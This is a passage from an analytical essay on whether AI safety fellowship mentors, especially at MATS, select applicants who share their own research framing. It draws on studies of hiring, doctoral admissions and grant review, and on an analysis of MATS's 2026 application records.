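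All this strongly supports matching on topic, but only weakly supports matching on belief. Sharkey lacks expertise in singular learning theory, but he could presumably help a fellow with familiar experiments even if the fellow's reasons for running them were new to him. Disagreement would cause trouble when the purpose of an experiment determines what counts as success. If the mentor wants a tool that catches deception and the fellow wants to understand neural networks for their own sake, they may disagree about when the project is finished.

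### Hands for an existing agenda

Mentors also benefit from research assistance, according to MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 program. *Picking mentors for research programmes*, written by a former participant, reports that some mentors mostly wanted engineers to implement their experiments, while others wanted assistants to help develop their agendas, or people who could find their own line of research. Some fellows wavered at the start because they had expected more direction than their mentors meant to give.

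Employers have mostly wanted people who extend existing work. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 report on an earlier set of interviews, ranks demand for several types of people. "Connectors" start new research agendas, "Iterators" develop established ones through experiments, and "Amplifiers" help teams grow. Iterators ranked first at the large AI companies' safety teams, at small technical organizations and in independent research. Only growing organizations of 10 to 30 people ranked Amplifiers above Iterators.

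Teichman still found a strong preference for Iterators in late 2025. But most of the technical organizations he interviewed for MATS expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of experiments. In early 2026, Ryan Kidd also discussed why demand was starting to change as coding agents lowered the engineering barrier, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. It is hard to know how far to trust these forecasts. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not explicitly assessed this, though the types still seemed solid.

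Mentors who need help with their research have reason to select for speed and technical skill. If anything, this need makes applicants' beliefs less important, because someone who implements another person's experiments makes fewer decisions that depend on a framing. If demand does move toward Connectors, a preference for agreement will do more harm, since people who start new agendas usually think the existing ones have missed something. Teichman's report grants that producing people who set agendas may be worth more to the field than producing more people to work on current ones. A mentor has little incentive to act on this, because the mentor gets the research assistance now, while the whole field shares the benefit of a new agenda later.

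### Liking people who agree

Mentors may also just like people who resemble them. *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field studies. Liking someone correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity. Actual similarity therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in liking, which is a lot for a single factor. It mattered in studies where people never interacted or did so briefly, but its effect was significantly smaller once they had interacted.

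Mentors read applications mostly from people they have never met, and some then interview applicants for 15 to 30 minutes, so they choose at a stage when similarity strongly affects how much people like each other. But liking someone isn't the same as selecting them professionally, and experiments on evaluators are better evidence about selection.

Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, used 240 laboratory studies to compare two proposed explanations for the effect. One is that people find agreement rewarding, and the other is that they treat it as information about what the other person is like. A mentor who likes an applicant because agreement is rewarding has learned nothing about the applicant's ability, while one who treats agreement as information is making an inference that could be correct.

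### Does agreement show good judgment?

A mentor might reasonably treat acceptance of their framing as a sign of good judgment, because if the framing is right, people with good judgment should be more likely to accept it. The strength of that sign depends on how likely the framing is to be right and how often people with poor judgment also accept it.

Suppose there are two rival framings, one of them right, and a mentor is 90% sure of the one they hold. Good judges accept the true framing 80% of the time. If the mentor is right, then, good judges agree with the mentor 80% of the time, and if the mentor is wrong, they agree 20% of the time. The chance that a good judge agrees is

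0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Poor judges accept the mentor's framing half the time, whether or not it is true. Agreement is therefore 0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48 times as likely from a good judge as from a poor one. By Bayes' rule, the mentor should multiply the odds that the applicant is a good judge by 1.48. If half of all applicants are good judges, agreement raises the odds from 1 to 1.48 and the probability from 50% to about 60%.

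The table shows how that 50% changes under different assumptions. In the last row, poor judges have learned which answer the mentor expects and give it 80% of the time.

| Assumptions | Good judges who agree | Poor judges who agree | Ratio | Chance of good judgment if applicant agrees | Chance if applicant disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor 90% sure | 74% | 50% | 1.48 | 60% | 34% |
| Mentor 60% sure | 56% | 50% | 1.12 | 53% | 47% |
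| Mentor 90% sure, poor judges coached | 74% | 80% | 0.93 | 48% | 57% |

If a mentor is 60% confident in their framing, an applicant's agreement provides almost no evidence of good judgment, and if applicants have been coached, agreement counts slightly against them. At 90% confidence, agreement stops helping once more than 74% of poor judges give the expected answer. That could easily happen when the mentor's essays are public and applicants have weeks to read them.

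Agreement is weak evidence compared with a decent work test. Even if the mentor is completely certain, agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. A test that 80% of good judges and 20% of poor judges pass has a ratio of 4, which raises the probability that an applicant is a good judge from 50% to 80%. Adding agreement, at a ratio of 1.48, raises it to about 86% if the two pieces of evidence are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the mentor had graded the test higher because the applicant agreed.

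The mentor can fairly reply that in practice there are more than two framings. Suppose there are four, and poor judges choose among them at random, so they accept the mentor's only 25% of the time. If good judges who miss the true framing spread themselves evenly over the other three, about 73% of good judges still agree with the mentor, and the ratio rises to 2.9. Agreement is therefore much better evidence of good judgment when a framing is unpopular and people are unlikely to adopt it by chance. But people who apply to a stream have seldom chosen its framing at random. If nearly all of them already hold it, good and poor judges alike, their agreement is again weak evidence of good judgment.

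Much also depends on whether the mentor is justified in being 90% confident. Two mentors with incompatible framings can't both be right, however confident they are. A program director with no view on which is right should give each framing a 50% chance. The ratio is then 1, so the director would have no reason to treat agreement with either mentor as a sign of good judgment.

Mentors may come to trust people because those people agree with them, which would make their opinions a weaker check on the mentors' confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people assess advisers. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. Half never learned whether they had been right, but they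 could still tell better advisers from worse ones, apparently by treating agreement as a sign of reliability, especially when they felt sure of their own answer.

Using agreement to judge an adviser works when the adviser's errors are independent of the judge's. When they make the same errors, the judge overrates the adviser, and Pescetelli and Yeung found corresponding distortions in later experiments. Mentors are mostly in the same position as the volunteers who got no feedback, because nobody can yet observe how alignment works out in systems far more advanced than today's. An applicant who learned about the problem from the mentor's writing is also likely to share the mentor's errors.

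A small bias in the mentor can cause a large distortion. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) models people who judge news sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. The model defines accuracy as correlation with the truth. Suppose a reader's reasoning has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with a political slant. Her reasoning would then correlate at 0.2 with a perfectly accurate source and at 0.1 with a source that reports only the slant. If she knows how noisy her reasoning is but not that it is biased, she divides 0.1 by 0.2 and concludes that the slanted source has an accuracy of 0.5, though its real accuracy is zero. She would trust it more than an unbiased source whose real accuracy is 0.4.

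Gentzkow and colleagues find that people who see a wide range of sources can still trust the wrong ones. By analogy, a mentor who interviews applicants with many different views could still trust the wrong applicants. The mentor would do better to ask for reasons as well as conclusions, as Hubinger does when he invites applicants to attack his paper's weakest argument. A coached applicant can easily repeat a conclusion but would have more trouble finding a flaw that the mentor had missed.

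Performance data could in principle show whether agreement predicts good research, but the most obvious source, mentors' ratings of their fellows, may be biased by agreement itself. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses these ratings as its benchmark. Mentors rate "mission alignment" along with domain skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety. Commitment to the mission is broader than agreement with a framing, but a mentor could confuse the two. Agreement might then raise a fellow's rating without improving the research.

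### The case for specialization

A mentor could accept all this and reply that each stream centers on one agenda, so no single stream has to represent the whole field. A laboratory that studies one protein doesn't have to admit someone who thinks the protein is unimportant, and that person can join another laboratory. With around 100 mentors, a program could cover many framings even if everyone within each stream shared the same one. Uniform streams might even increase variety, because a small group with an unusual framing may need a few years among sympathetic colleagues to turn it into something outsiders can test.

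This reply justifies several kinds of selection. Demski can require mathematics, Conmy can prefer experimenters, and any mentor can turn down someone who would be bored by the work. A mentor with an unfinished and unpopular theory may reasonably want at least one fellow who believes in it enough to make many decisions alone. But people can share an agenda without sharing a framing, so specializing in interpretability, for example, doesn't justify rejecting a fellow who disagrees with the mentor about what the experiments are for.

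Specialization also leaves a stream without the people most likely to notice that the mentor's premise is wrong. MATS says it wants fellows to be familiar with other agendas as well as having depth in one. The organizations in Teichman's interviews for MATS similarly recommended that researchers learn which threat models are plausible and what assumptions underlie different approaches. Fellows can read about those assumptions elsewhere, but they will hear them defended in weekly meetings only if someone there holds them.

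The comparison with laboratories also assumes that a rejected skeptic can go elsewhere. An applicant who doubts that interpretability matters can apply to a stream on AI control, but changing topics doesn't help someone who wants to do interpretability for reasons that no interpretability mentor finds convincing.

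## What do studies of academic and professional selection show?

Sociologists and economists have studied how universities, funders and employers choose between people and projects. Their results seem to conflict, because some evaluators favor whatever is close to them and others mark it down. This is partly because the researchers defined closeness in different ways.

An applicant can resemble a mentor in background, topic, method or belief, and can easily be similar in one of these ways but not another. For example, a theorist and an engineer may agree completely about the danger of AI but be unable to follow each other's papers. Evidence that evaluators favor people from their own university is therefore weak evidence that they favor people who share their framing.

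### Hiring people with a familiar background

Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied how elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms hire graduates. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and she spent nine months in the recruiting department of one firm. When she asked the interviewees to rank the criteria they used in job interviews, 60% put "fit" first (30 of the 40 in law, 26 in banking and 16 in consulting).

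Interviewers judged fit mostly by a candidate's hobbies, life experience and manner, and little by how the candidate worked. A hiring manager at a law firm that prided itself on being scrappy rejected a made-up candidate with good enough grades and relevant experience because his résumé listed lacrosse, squash and crew. About four-fifths of interviewers asked themselves whether they would want to be stranded in an airport with the candidate, or a similar question. They explained that they spent most of their waking hours with colleagues, and firms hoped that people who fit in would stay longer. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week has less reason to care about the fellow's hobbies.

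Rivera also found that interviewers often defined merit by their own experience. Many did so deliberately because they believed people like them would succeed as they had. Former college athletes valued varsity sports above other activities. Interviewers who had earned high grades thought grades mattered, while those with lower grades tended to discount them. Firms also told interviewers to look for interest in the firm, and one consultant rated a candidate highly on this because she had reasoned about where to work the same way he had. A mentor who grades an applicant's theory of impact could easily make the same mistake.

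Fit mattered least in consulting, even though new consultants do the most teamwork. Only the consulting firms gave candidates a business problem to work through for 20 to 30 minutes, and Rivera thinks this gave interviewers something else to judge. Work tests in fellowship applications might help in the same way. But the three industries differ in other respects, and 40% of the consultants still put fit first. Even on the business problems, interviewers preferred candidates who reasoned the way the interviewers themselves did, whether by quick arithmetic or by intuition.

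Rivera's figures come from what interviewers told her about their criteria, so they don't measure how much a shared hobby raised anyone's chance of an offer. She was not allowed to sit in on the interviews. According to Kellogg Insight, a publication of her business school, she thinks hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when managers look for people who share the organization's values, but she thinks most managers look for people who share their own background and interests instead.

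### Admitting doctoral students

Doctoral admissions are a closer parallel, since professors choose people they will train. For *Inside Graduate Admissions*, Posselt (2016) spent two years studying 10 highly ranked programs at three American universities, in fields from astrophysics to classics. She conducted 86 interviews with 62 faculty members and 6 graduate students, most of whom sat on admissions committees, and observed meetings and recruitment events in 6 of the programs.

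Grades, test scores and the reputation of an applicant's college strongly influenced who made the short list. Committees then weighed many other considerations, and Posselt concluded that deference to "fit" with the status quo was a core determinant of who seemed admissible. Familiarity was part of this. Committees favored applicants whose recommenders they knew personally or by reputation, according to Ju's *In grad school admissions, whom you know still matters a lot*, an account of a later article by Posselt. A preference for applicants from familiar networks could affect alignment fellowships through references, but it need not select for shared views, because a professor can trust a recommender and still disagree with them about most of the field's open questions.

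The evidence on whether academics prefer students who share their ideas is mixed. Inside Higher Ed, reporting on an earlier article from the same research, quotes a physicist who would rather teach someone who "can continue my mission". He was comparing such students with those who drop out because the work is too hard, so he may only have wanted students who would finish, not disciples. An economist thought that people in his department cared most about intellectual diversity and wanted students with different interests who would write very different theses.

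The committees Posselt studied also considered the cohort as a whole, and sometimes preferred an applicant who would improve the balance between specialties. One philosophy committee wanted a cohort of 13, which is large enough to include people with incompatible views. A mentor with two places has much less room for such a mix, although a program that admits 120 fellows has more than any of these committees.

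### Judging work on a familiar topic

Michèle Lamont studied American funding panels in the social sciences and humanities (2009). According to Rivera's summary, she found that panelists were more likely to recommend proposals on topics similar to their own research interests. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) quotes two of her panelists. One thought a project on food was excellent, suspected that this was because it resonated with their own life, and worried that excellence is partly "what looks most like you". The other, a keen dancer, had liked a proposal about dance.

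Lamont told University Affairs, a Canadian magazine, that about 35% of panelists also considered diversity of discipline or institution, while roughly 15% emphasized gender, ethnicity or race. Panelists who try to spread awards across disciplines may partly offset their own tastes, but interviews can't show how far they succeed or how much a familiar topic affects a score.

An experiment at an American medical school measured the effect of topic and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran the experiment within a real competition for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 faculty members, some of whom worked on the disease and some of whom didn't, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10, for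 a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

The researchers measured distance by having a librarian assign each proposal keywords from a standard medical vocabulary, then comparing these with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for proposal quality and evaluator generosity, the most distant pairing scored 0.86 points higher than the closest, about half a standard deviation of the adjusted scores. Proposals were assigned at random, so evaluators closer to a proposal's topic can't have been harsher simply because they received worse proposals.

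Boudreau and colleagues considered whether evaluators were marking down their competitors. If so, the penalty should have jumped for the very closest work, or for close work that was also highly novel, and neither happened. They think instead that experts notice more flaws. In support, they found that a ranking by only the closest evaluators moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150, and that the experts seemed to make finer distinctions among the best proposals. Nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't check the experts' judgments against it. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reports that in another study from 2016, the reviewers who knew a field best also often gave the harshest critiques.

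This is strong evidence against the idea that experts automatically favor their own topic. But the experiment doesn't show how evaluators treat someone who works on their topic but rejects their premises, because keywords don't capture beliefs. An interpretability researcher who thinks the agenda will fail would have nearly the same keywords as one who thinks it is humanity's best hope.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored worse, though among the least novel, a little more novelty went with higher scores. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so this result relies on statistical controls for the proposals' other features, and very novel ideas may be worse on average. If evaluators do undervalue them, a mentor could end up with a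 like-minded group without preferring people who agree with them. The mentor might reject a proposal with an unfamiliar framing because it was hard to follow, and still believe that they would welcome dissent.

### Favoritism and better information

An evaluator who recommends more people from their own area may be playing favorites or may know something that others don't. Keeping such evaluators out of the decision would remedy favoritism, but it would be a mistake if only they can tell good work from bad. The economist Danielle Li found a way to distinguish favoritism from expertise.

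She proposes looking at weak and strong applicants separately. Better information helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, because the evaluator is less likely to mistake one for the other, whereas favoritism helps both. The invented figures below show each group's chance of funding, assuming the two groups are the same size.

| Evaluator from the applicant's area | Weak applicants | Strong applicants | Average | Gap |
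|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 points |
| Better informed only | 5% | 35% | 20% | 30 points |
| Favors the area only | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20 points |
| Both | 10% | 40% | 25% | 30 points |

Looking only at the average would reveal favoritism in the last two rows but nothing in the second. The effect of better information appears in the gap between strong and weak applicants. In the last row, strong applicants gain from both favoritism and better information, while for weak applicants favoritism cancels the harm that better information would do.

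Li applied this reasoning to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Her draft paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which covers almost 100,000 grant applications, gives the fullest description of her method. She needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they publish it whether or not they win the grant. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that the same people published soon afterward, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the papers' citations.

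She treated an applicant and a reviewer as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good researchers get more citations, so comparing related with unrelated applicants would have mixed the effect of being related with the effect of quality. Instead, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have similar qualifications to temporary ones but more influence over the committee.

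Teplitskiy and colleagues report that each additional permanent member of the review committee who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2% in the published version of the study and 3.1% in the draft. Reviewers favored applicants from their own area, but they were also better at identifying the strong ones. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of NIH-funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

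Three percent is a narrow margin, and it depends on citations being a good measure of quality. Researchers who share a mistaken assumption will still cite one another. If a whole subfield is mistaken, Li's method would count the papers it cites most as high-quality work and its reviewers' preference for them as expertise. This matters less in biomedicine than it would in a field whose main predictions concern systems that don't exist yet, because experiments and patient outcomes eventually correct many errors in biomedicine.

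The two studies seem to disagree, since closeness to an evaluator helped applicants in Li's and hurt them in Boudreau and colleagues'. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in committee, whereas their own evaluators scored anonymous proposals alone. The studies also measured closeness differently. Li used citations, which usually mean that the reviewer found the applicant's work useful, while Boudreau and colleagues used only overlap in topic. Both results could hold for the same expert, who might find more faults than anyone else in a proposal from their own area and still argue for a researcher they respect.

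### Schools of thought

Belief is harder to study than topic because it isn't indexed by keyword. Travis and Collins tried to observe it directly in 1991 by sitting in on committees that awarded physics grants. They argued that people worried too much about favoritism toward friends and institutions and too little about favoritism toward ideas, which they called cognitive particularism. Teplitskiy and colleagues recount that committee members thought they needed to know which camp a referee belonged to in order to interpret the referee's report. In one case, all the referees came from the same camp, and a committee member called them a "mutual admiration society" and asked the organizers for more reports.

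This is good evidence that experts expect like-minded colleagues to be generous to one another. It is also evidence that a committee can notice the problem and correct it, but observing a few meetings can't show how often either happens.

Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for the same thing in the files of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal suited the study because it asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. It also accepts about 70% of submissions and has no limit on space, so reviewers gain little by keeping rivals out. The researchers measured how close each reviewer was to the authors in the co-authorship network, then compared reviewers of the same manuscript so that differences in quality between manuscripts couldn't affect the result.

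On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the authors in the coauthorship network. Friendship might explain the higher scores from former coauthors, but coauthors of coauthors also gave about 0.09 points more than more distant reviewers, and neither of these last two groups had much to gain from helping the authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues infer that people who are close in the network tend to share views about which methods and assumptions are sound, and so find each other's work more convincing.

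That inference is plausible, but the study never measured anyone's views. Shared methods would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who knows a technique well may be more willing to trust results obtained with it. The authors' choice of reviewers would also produce it. *PLOS ONE* let authors suggest reviewers at the time, and authors had suggested more than half of the coauthors who reviewed their work, but a smaller share of the more distant reviewers. Authors presumably suggest people who will like the paper. The estimates adjust for a reviewer's prominence, but not for whether the authors had suggested that reviewer.

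The effect was also small compared with other causes of disagreement between reviewers. An unsympathetic reviewer put an author at a disadvantage, but the scores depended mostly on luck. Closeness explained less than 1% of the variation in scores between reviewers of the same manuscript. Agreement between reviewers was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is about as poor as at journals that also ask reviewers to judge a paper's importance.

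### From reviewers to mentors

A mentor has to meet a skeptical mentee every week, while a reviewer who funds a skeptic never has to meet that person again, so mentors will probably care more about agreement than the NIH or *PLOS ONE* reviewers did. But mentors also have more reason than reviewers to avoid favoring a weak ally, because they would have to supervise that person for 12 weeks. Because these pressures oppose each other, studies of reviewers can't establish how strong a mentor's preference is. Rivera's interviewers are more like mentors, since they might work closely with the people they hired, and they cared a great deal about similarity, though mostly similarity of background.

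A small preference could have a large effect when few applicants get in. Suppose half of a large applicant pool shares the mentors' framing, the two halves are equally good, and scores follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the like-minded half gets a bonus of about 0.27 standard deviations. That matches the 0.23 points by which former coauthors' scores of a paper at *PLOS ONE* exceeded those of the most distant reviewers. At that journal's acceptance rate of 70%, like-minded people would make up about 53% of those admitted. At the 5.7% rate of MATS in summer 2026, they would make up about 63%. With the smaller bonus that coauthors of coauthors gave, about 0.1 standard deviations, they would get about 55% of the places at MATS's rate.

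These figures illustrate how competition magnifies a bias. They aren't estimates for MATS, where nobody has measured such a bonus. They also depend on every mentor favoring the same framing. If mentors had different framings, their preferences would partly cancel out across a program.

The harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found probably matters less when mentors select applicants than it did in their experiment. Their evaluators scored randomly assigned proposals, whereas mentors mostly see people who chose their stream because of its topic. If all the applicants are in the closest fifth of the range, differences in distance should change their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The mentor may be hard on everyone, but this won't change their ranking much. It would matter more if one expert scored applicants to many agendas, since people working on the expert's own topic could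 then rank below equally good people working on other topics.

Li's result does apply here as a reason not to simply take the choice away from mentors. Mentors are probably better than outsiders at judging work close to their own, but they can judge a skeptic's work on the same topic just as well. The same reasoning would justify a preference for people who share the mentor's framing only if that preference added useful information, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

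The physics committee could ask for reports from another camp because somebody recognized that all the referees belonged to the same one. A mentor reading applications alone also lacks a colleague who could point this out, and a co-mentor from the same stream may not notice it.

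## What do the application data of one large fellowship show?

More direct evidence about alignment mentors comes from MATS's summer 2026 round. Applicants ranked AI risks by priority, and mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. Mentors more often ranked applicants whose order of risks was close to the program's reference order. A preference for agreement is one of several possible explanations.

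### An analysis of MATS's own records

The figures come from an online report of 31 short analyses, dated May 10, 2026, with no named author. A machine probably did much of the work. In the report, MATS describes one problem as "saved to project memory", and other pages cite an instruction file of the kind that Anthropic's coding assistant reads. According to the error log, a software fault that would have silently emptied the column recording whom mentors ranked was fixed before the analyses ran.

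MATS's website doesn't appear to mention the report, but its contents strongly suggest that it came from MATS. The report uses anonymized application records that few people outside the program could have. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* credits someone called Sanyu with noticing a fault in the application form, and MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page identifies him as the program manager who runs the application process.

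The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables. One describes references from government or policy organizations as a negative sign, but the table beside it shows that mentors ranked applicants with such references more often than applicants without them. The tables are more reliable because they come directly from the calculations, but they don't always agree with each other. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 804 people who reached the mentor stage, while other pages count 1,059. This may be because the larger number includes everyone with a recorded application to a stream, while the smaller one relies on a field that records the furthest stage each applicant reached.

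Each stream submitted a ranked list of the applicants it wanted. The report's main outcome is whether an applicant appeared on at least one list. In total, 189 applicants did, including the 126 who received offers.

### The theory-of-change score

MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* uses three measures of whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons". One is the theory-of-change score, which compares an applicant's order of risks with a reference order. It measures reasons only indirectly, since a sincere person can disagree with the reference order. The analysis doesn't list the risks or give the reference order, so readers can't tell which opinions lowered a score.

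MATS divided the 2,199 applicants with a score into fifths. The first four columns below come from its table, and the last two come from multiplying each group's size by the share of the group that mentors ranked.

| Fifth of applicants by score | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by mentors | Number ranked | Share of all those ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 | 9% |
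| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 | 12% |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 | 20% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 | 25% |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 | 34% |

Applicants with scores in the highest fifth were four times as likely as those in the lowest to appear on a mentor's ranked list. The highest fifth made up 19% of applicants and 34% of those ranked, which gives a homophily index of about 0.18. This is clearly above chance but far below the value for a uniform group. The lowest three fifths made up 41% of those ranked, and mentors left 85% of the highest fifth unranked.

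The AUC was 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688), which means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time. The composite score from central review had an AUC of 0.712 across all tracks, according to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*. A single question about risks therefore did nearly as well as a detailed assessment of skills, although the composite was designed for the empirical track and would presumably do worse on the others.

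### Before and after mentors see an application

Central review removes some applicants before mentors rank them, so part of the pattern could have arisen at that stage. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC of the theory-of-change score was 0.612 (interval 0.562 to 0.661). MATS calls this a substantial drop and concludes that most of the effect comes from the earlier stages.

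The tables don't support that conclusion well. The score was 0.146 above chance in the full pool and 0.112 above chance at the mentor stage, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage, and the two intervals overlap. The composite lost more, with its AUC on the empirical track falling from 0.823 to 0.678. That drop is expected because central review used the composite to decide who advanced. Most people with low composites had been removed, so the rest were more alike on that measure and it could no longer separate them as well.

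A second outcome also suggests that mentors were responsible for part of the effect. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* counts an applicant as engaged if at least one stream invited them to an interview or work test, sent them a take-home task, or ranked them. In the lowest fifth by theory-of-change score, streams engaged with 15.8% of applicants and ranked 3.8%, or about 24% of those they engaged with. In the highest fifth, they engaged with 30.7% and ranked 15.1%, or 49% of those they engaged with. Among applicants who had attracted a mentor's interest, those in the highest fifth were therefore about twice as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest.

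By then, though, mentors had often seen interviews and work tests. They may have been responding to better answers from applicants who also had high scores, and the analysis doesn't establish whether mentors saw the scores.

### Ability, knowledge and agreement

The theory-of-change score may be a stand-in for ability. If able people tend to give the reference order, mentors who care only about ability will still rank more high scorers. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests whether the score helps to predict mentors' choices once the composite is known. Among the 791 empirical applicants, the AUC rose from 0.678 with the composite alone to 0.705 with both, and the interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.062.

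Even two unrelated signals with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.612 would together reach only about 0.706, assuming both follow bell curves. The observed 0.705 is almost exactly what we would expect if the theory-of-change score were unrelated to the skills in the composite, which counts against the score being merely a stand-in for those skills. But the evidence is weak, because the interval includes zero and because removing people with low composites can hide a link between the two scores that existed in the full pool. Mentors may also value abilities that the composite doesn't capture.

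Knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation. Since MATS expects applicants to know AI risk models already, many will know roughly which risks the program takes most seriously. A low score could come from an informed skeptic who rejects the reference order, a newcomer who has never thought about it, or someone who filled in the form in a hurry. A mentor could turn down the newcomer and the careless applicant for reasons unrelated to belief. If nearly everyone in the lowest fifth was new to the subject or careless, the fourfold difference would not be evidence of how mentors treat dissent. A short written explanation of each applicant's order would have helped to separate these kinds of applicants.

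Even if the score measured only agreement, it could miss like-minded selection, because it compares every applicant with the same reference order rather than with the views of the mentor who is choosing. In one program, half the mentors and half the applicants might hold framing A and the rest framing B, with every mentor taking only people who share their framing. If the reference order expressed framing A, half of those chosen would match it, the same share as in the applicant pool, so the AUC would be 0.5 even though the selection was entirely like-minded. Conversely, an AUC of 0.646 could arise if mentors of both framings just wanted people who knew the field.

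A ranking of risks also covers only part of an applicant's framing. It shows what they think the danger is, but not what they think makes it hard to address or what kind of work would help. An agent-foundations theorist and an interpretability researcher could both rank misaligned AI first and still consider each other's agendas dead ends.

The score might nevertheless influence later rounds. A memo had argued that MATS should filter more aggressively for commitment to AI safety, and MATS treats the score's association with mentors' choices as partial evidence on that proposal. MATS recommends keeping the question as a "cheap and effective screen". "Effective" here means only that the score predicted which applicants mentors ranked. The summer 2026 program had not begun when the report appeared, so there were no data on whether high scorers did better research. If mentors do favor agreement,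 a screen designed to predict their choices will also select for it.

### Programs, referees and repeat applications

The simplest measure of applicants' past involvement in AI safety barely predicts mentors' choices. Past involvement should predict them well if mentors wanted people already immersed in the AI safety community. The measure is the number of kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programs, that applicants said on the form they had taken part in. It had an AUC of 0.525 in the full pool and 0.518 among empirical applicants at the mentor stage. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives 0.572 for what should be the same measure in the same 791 people. Nothing in either analysis explains the difference, but the signal is weak on any of these figures.

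The length of applicants' involvement was a somewhat better predictor, with an AUC of 0.597 in the full pool, although only 1,235 people gave a usable answer. The fault that Sanyu noticed swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programs, so the data can't reliably show which programs helped. MATS suggests that the count of activities measures commitment poorly because a serious research program and a short course add equally to it. The count's weak result is therefore evidence against mentors rewarding a long list of activities, but not against their rewarding deep involvement.

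References were more clearly associated with selection. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, an AI labeler sorted each applicant's referees into eight types. Mentors ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization, or 19.6%, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. This difference of 12.4 percentage points was by far the largest for any type of referee. The difference was 4.1 points for academics in AI or machine learning, 3.9 for referees from a government or policy organization, and −4.8 for employers in an unrelated industry.

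Some of the 12-point difference arises because the comparison group included 412 people with no categorized reference. Mentors ranked only three of them, and MATS notes that many people without references had dropped out early in the process. Excluding these 412 leaves 1,541 applicants whose referees all came from elsewhere. Mentors ranked 137 of them, or 8.9%, which reduces the difference to 10.7 points.

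At the mentor stage, ranked empirical applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have a referee from a safety organization (AUC 0.568). A referee who knows the field may give mentors better information about an applicant's ability, or may reassure them simply because the name is familiar, as Posselt found in doctoral admissions. Evidence from the previous round is too thin to decide between these explanations. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with such a referee later received slightly better ratings from mentors, but among 59 fellows with complete data, having one did not improve on predictions from central review scores.

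Familiarity with the field or with the application process may also explain why people who had applied before did better. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentor stage, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, although MATS plays down any difference at this stage. The two groups' average composites were almost equal, at 2.51 and 2.44 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the composite explains little of this gap. Returning applicants may have learned what mentors want to hear, but they may also have become better researchers, and people whose first attempt went badly may not have applied again.

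### Differences between streams

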